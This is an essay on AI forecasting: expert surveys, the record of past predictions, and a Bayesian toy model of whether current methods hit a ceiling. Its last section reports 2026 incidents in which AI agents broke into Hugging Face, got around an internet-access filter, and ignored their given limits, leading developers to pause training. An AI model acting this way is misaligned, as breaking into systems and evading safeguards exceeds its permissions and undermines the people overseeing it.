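Several of Alexander's readers raised continual learning. Developers freeze a model's parameters before release, so it can only take notes on the job, whereas people keep learning for as long as they work. In the comments at Astral Codex Ten, one reader argued that continual learning needs a different architecture and that no amount of today's training can duplicate it. The reader also gave an economic reason why companies haven't pursued it. Each customer would need a separate copy of the model and would have to start again whenever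 the developer released a better one. If that is the main obstacle, a solution could come quickly once somebody is willing to pay for it, and the delay would be little evidence of how hard the problem is.

### What surveys of experts show

A survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) comes closer than any other to asking whether the current method has a limit. In its March 2025 report, 76% of 475 respondents, mostly researchers, thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. It isn't clear what respondents counted as a current approach. Reinforcement learning for reasoning was only just becoming standard, so some may have been thinking of larger text predictors.

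People can doubt current methods without doubting that AGI will arrive. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting world events. It asks them whether most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and if so when. Under the Institute's definition, an AGI system must beat a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost.

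In Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from spring 2026, the median expert put the chance at 80%. If it happens, the median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047. Multiplying the experts' medians together, which is only roughly legitimate, gives these chances:

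| By the end of | Chance that most of the panel agrees AGI exists |
|---|---|
| 2039 | 20% |
| 2050 | 40% |
| 2065 | 60% |
| 2099 | 80% |

The remaining 20% has to cover a permanent ceiling, a ban, a disaster and a panel that can't agree, so the forecasters give little weight to a lasting ceiling on AI in general. They disagree mostly about how many decades it will take, and a limit of today's methods could easily explain the later dates.

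Forecasters on Metaculus expect general AI much sooner. In late July 2026, their median date for the first general AI system was October 2032, though the site defines it differently. Toby Ord expects progress to slow appreciably from 2027, mainly because of cost, which is a resource limit. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, led by Yoshua Bengio, treats a slowdown, steady progress and a sharp acceleration as plausible before 2030.

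Earlier in the same expert survey, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the spread in the forecasts to disagreement between experts. The other half comes from each expert's own uncertainty, and would remain even if the experts settled their disagreements.

Forecasters' dates can also differ by years without any disagreement about a ceiling. One member of the AI Futures Project guessed that the biggest reason his dates differed from Kokotajlo's was "a pure vibes-level difference". Kokotajlo feels that today's coding agents lead to an Automated Coder in 2027 or 2028, while his colleague feels that it will take longer.

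Some published figures also mean less than they seem to. *Introducing LEAP*, a forum post about the same panel, reported a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030 and a 28% chance of slow progress. The survey had asked respondents to predict what share of the panel would later choose each description as the closest match, so the percentages were predicted vote shares rather than probabilities. The institute corrected the wording of its report after critics pointed this out.

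### How earlier forecasts turned out

Most of the AI forecasts that have come due since early 2025 were too slow. Todd (2026) checks his own forecasts and other people's in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. In August 2025 he expected the best FrontierMath score to be 32% by the end of 2026, which was more than most of the panel expected. The best score had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annual revenue to be $90 billion by the end of 2026, and it passed $100 billion in July. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a great open problem in mathematics was about 2054.

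Experts made the same error about METR's chart. In spring 2026 the median expert expected the best time horizon at 80% success to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Before the survey closed, METR added a model with a horizon of 3.1 hours.

By Todd's account, the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Developments they predicted in six months tended to take six to 18 months. *AI 2027* was also slightly too fast. The AI Futures Project estimated in August that events had moved at about 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. Most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have a large effect on economic growth or employment.

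These misses represent fewer independent errors than they appear to. Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress of 2024 would last or fall back to the older rate, and that his forecasts were often halfway between the two. Other forecasters who hedged in the same way would all have underestimated progress on every measure that followed the trend. The misses are good evidence that the faster trend continued, but weaker evidence about what happens after 2027.

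It's also unclear whose forecasts to trust. Todd finds that superforecasters did worse than AI experts. But *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate in a 2022 contest, based on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Those questions also covered climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, so the overall result could hide a difference on AI.

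### A toy forecast

The following example uses invented inputs to show how much a possible ceiling affects a forecast. Suppose we want to estimate the chance that AI can do nearly all office work as well as a good professional by the end of 2031, five years after the end of 2026.

If today's methods have a ceiling below that level, someone has to find a new method. By Lindy's law, there is a 25% chance that one arrives within three years. That would leave two years to develop it, so we can use 25% as the chance of reaching the level within five years. If today's methods would work but money, power or data runs short, we might estimate 40%. If the trend continues, we might still estimate only 80%, because models might keep improving on tests but handle messy jobs badly.

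With weights of 30% on a limit of the method, 30% on a limit of resources and 40% on a continued trend, the forecast is

0.3 × 0.25 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 51.5%

| Weights | Method | Resources | Trend | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 30% | 30% | 40% | 51.5% |
| Ten points from trend to method | 40% | 30% | 30% | 46.0% |
| Ten points from trend to resources | 30% | 40% | 30% | 47.5% |
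| Ten points from resources to method | 40% | 20% | 40% | 50.0% |
| An optimist | 10% | 20% | 70% | 66.5% |
| A sceptic | 70% | 20% | 10% | 33.5% |

The optimist and the sceptic disagree about as strongly as two reasonable people could, yet the optimist's forecast of 66.5% is only about twice the sceptic's 33.5%. The sceptic's forecast is that high because she allows a 25% chance of a new method. If she cuts that chance to 5%, her forecast falls to 19.5%, while the same cut lowers the optimist's only to 64.5%. A sceptic defending a low forecast should therefore spend less time on the ceiling and more on why a new method would be slow to arrive.

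These weights would change if the leading models improved as quickly in 2027 as they did in 2026. We might give that a 30% chance if the method has a ceiling, 50% if resources are running short, and 90% if the trend continues. Using Bayes' rule, we multiply each starting weight by the matching chance, which gives 0.09, 0.15 and 0.36. We then divide each result by their total, 0.60, to get new weights of 15%, 25% and 60%. If the chances of success in each case stay the same, the forecast rises from 51.5% to about 62%.

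After a slow year, the same calculation gives 52.5%, 37.5% and 10%, and the forecast falls to about 36%. The drop is larger than the rise because a slow year would be the more surprising result.

A year of slow progress could also make a forecaster less certain about dates. A member of the AI Futures Project told a reader that if AI looked further off, the possible dates would spread over more years, partly because compute and the number of researchers would be growing more slowly by then.

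### Slowdowns that companies choose

A forecaster using Bayes' rule will draw the wrong conclusion from a slow year if they misjudge why it was slow. In 2026, developers slowed down on purpose. In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused some reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. In September, it paused training that let its most capable models use tools, after an agent got around a filter on its internet access. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within the limits it was given. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

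Suppose pauses like these spread and make 2027 a slow year. A slow year would then be almost certain whether or not the method had a ceiling. If we give it a 95% chance in all three cases, the weights don't change under Bayes' rule, and the probability of a ceiling stays at 30%. A forecaster who didn't know about the pauses would wrongly raise it to 52.5%.

The pauses could still lower the chance of success by 2031, because developers would have less time. Forecasters should account for this by lowering the 25%, the 40% and the 80%, and keep the weights the same. Similarly, when the United States banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973, airlines had less reason to buy fast aircraft, but engineers had not discovered anything new about how fast an aircraft could go.

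Careful forecasters separate how fast AI could advance from whether people will deliberately slow it down. The AI Futures Project had been vague about this distinction until August, when it decided to forecast what would happen if AI advanced as fast as is technically feasible. Its prediction for 2027 also assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the panel gave a separate probability that a major government would restrict the release of a model.

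But a pause can still be evidence of a technical limit. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of how it behaved, and few employers can use a model that ignores instructions, however capable it is. Halstead thinks such problems could become the bottleneck for automating coding. If developers failed to fix them for years, the slowdown would have a technical cause. A company whose models had stopped improving might also describe the halt as a voluntary pause.

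Outsiders can check whether a pause in training explains a plateau by looking at how fast the models were improving just before the pause, at developers who didn't stop, and at what happens afterwards. The Random Archivist reports in *2027*, a personal blog and a weak source, that OpenAI published a safety report on a newer model, Astra 6.2, in mid-November. If models resume their old rate of improvement once training restarts, the pause only delayed progress. There would be much better evidence that the method has a limit if models still didn't improve after the chips were running again, with plenty of money and data available.
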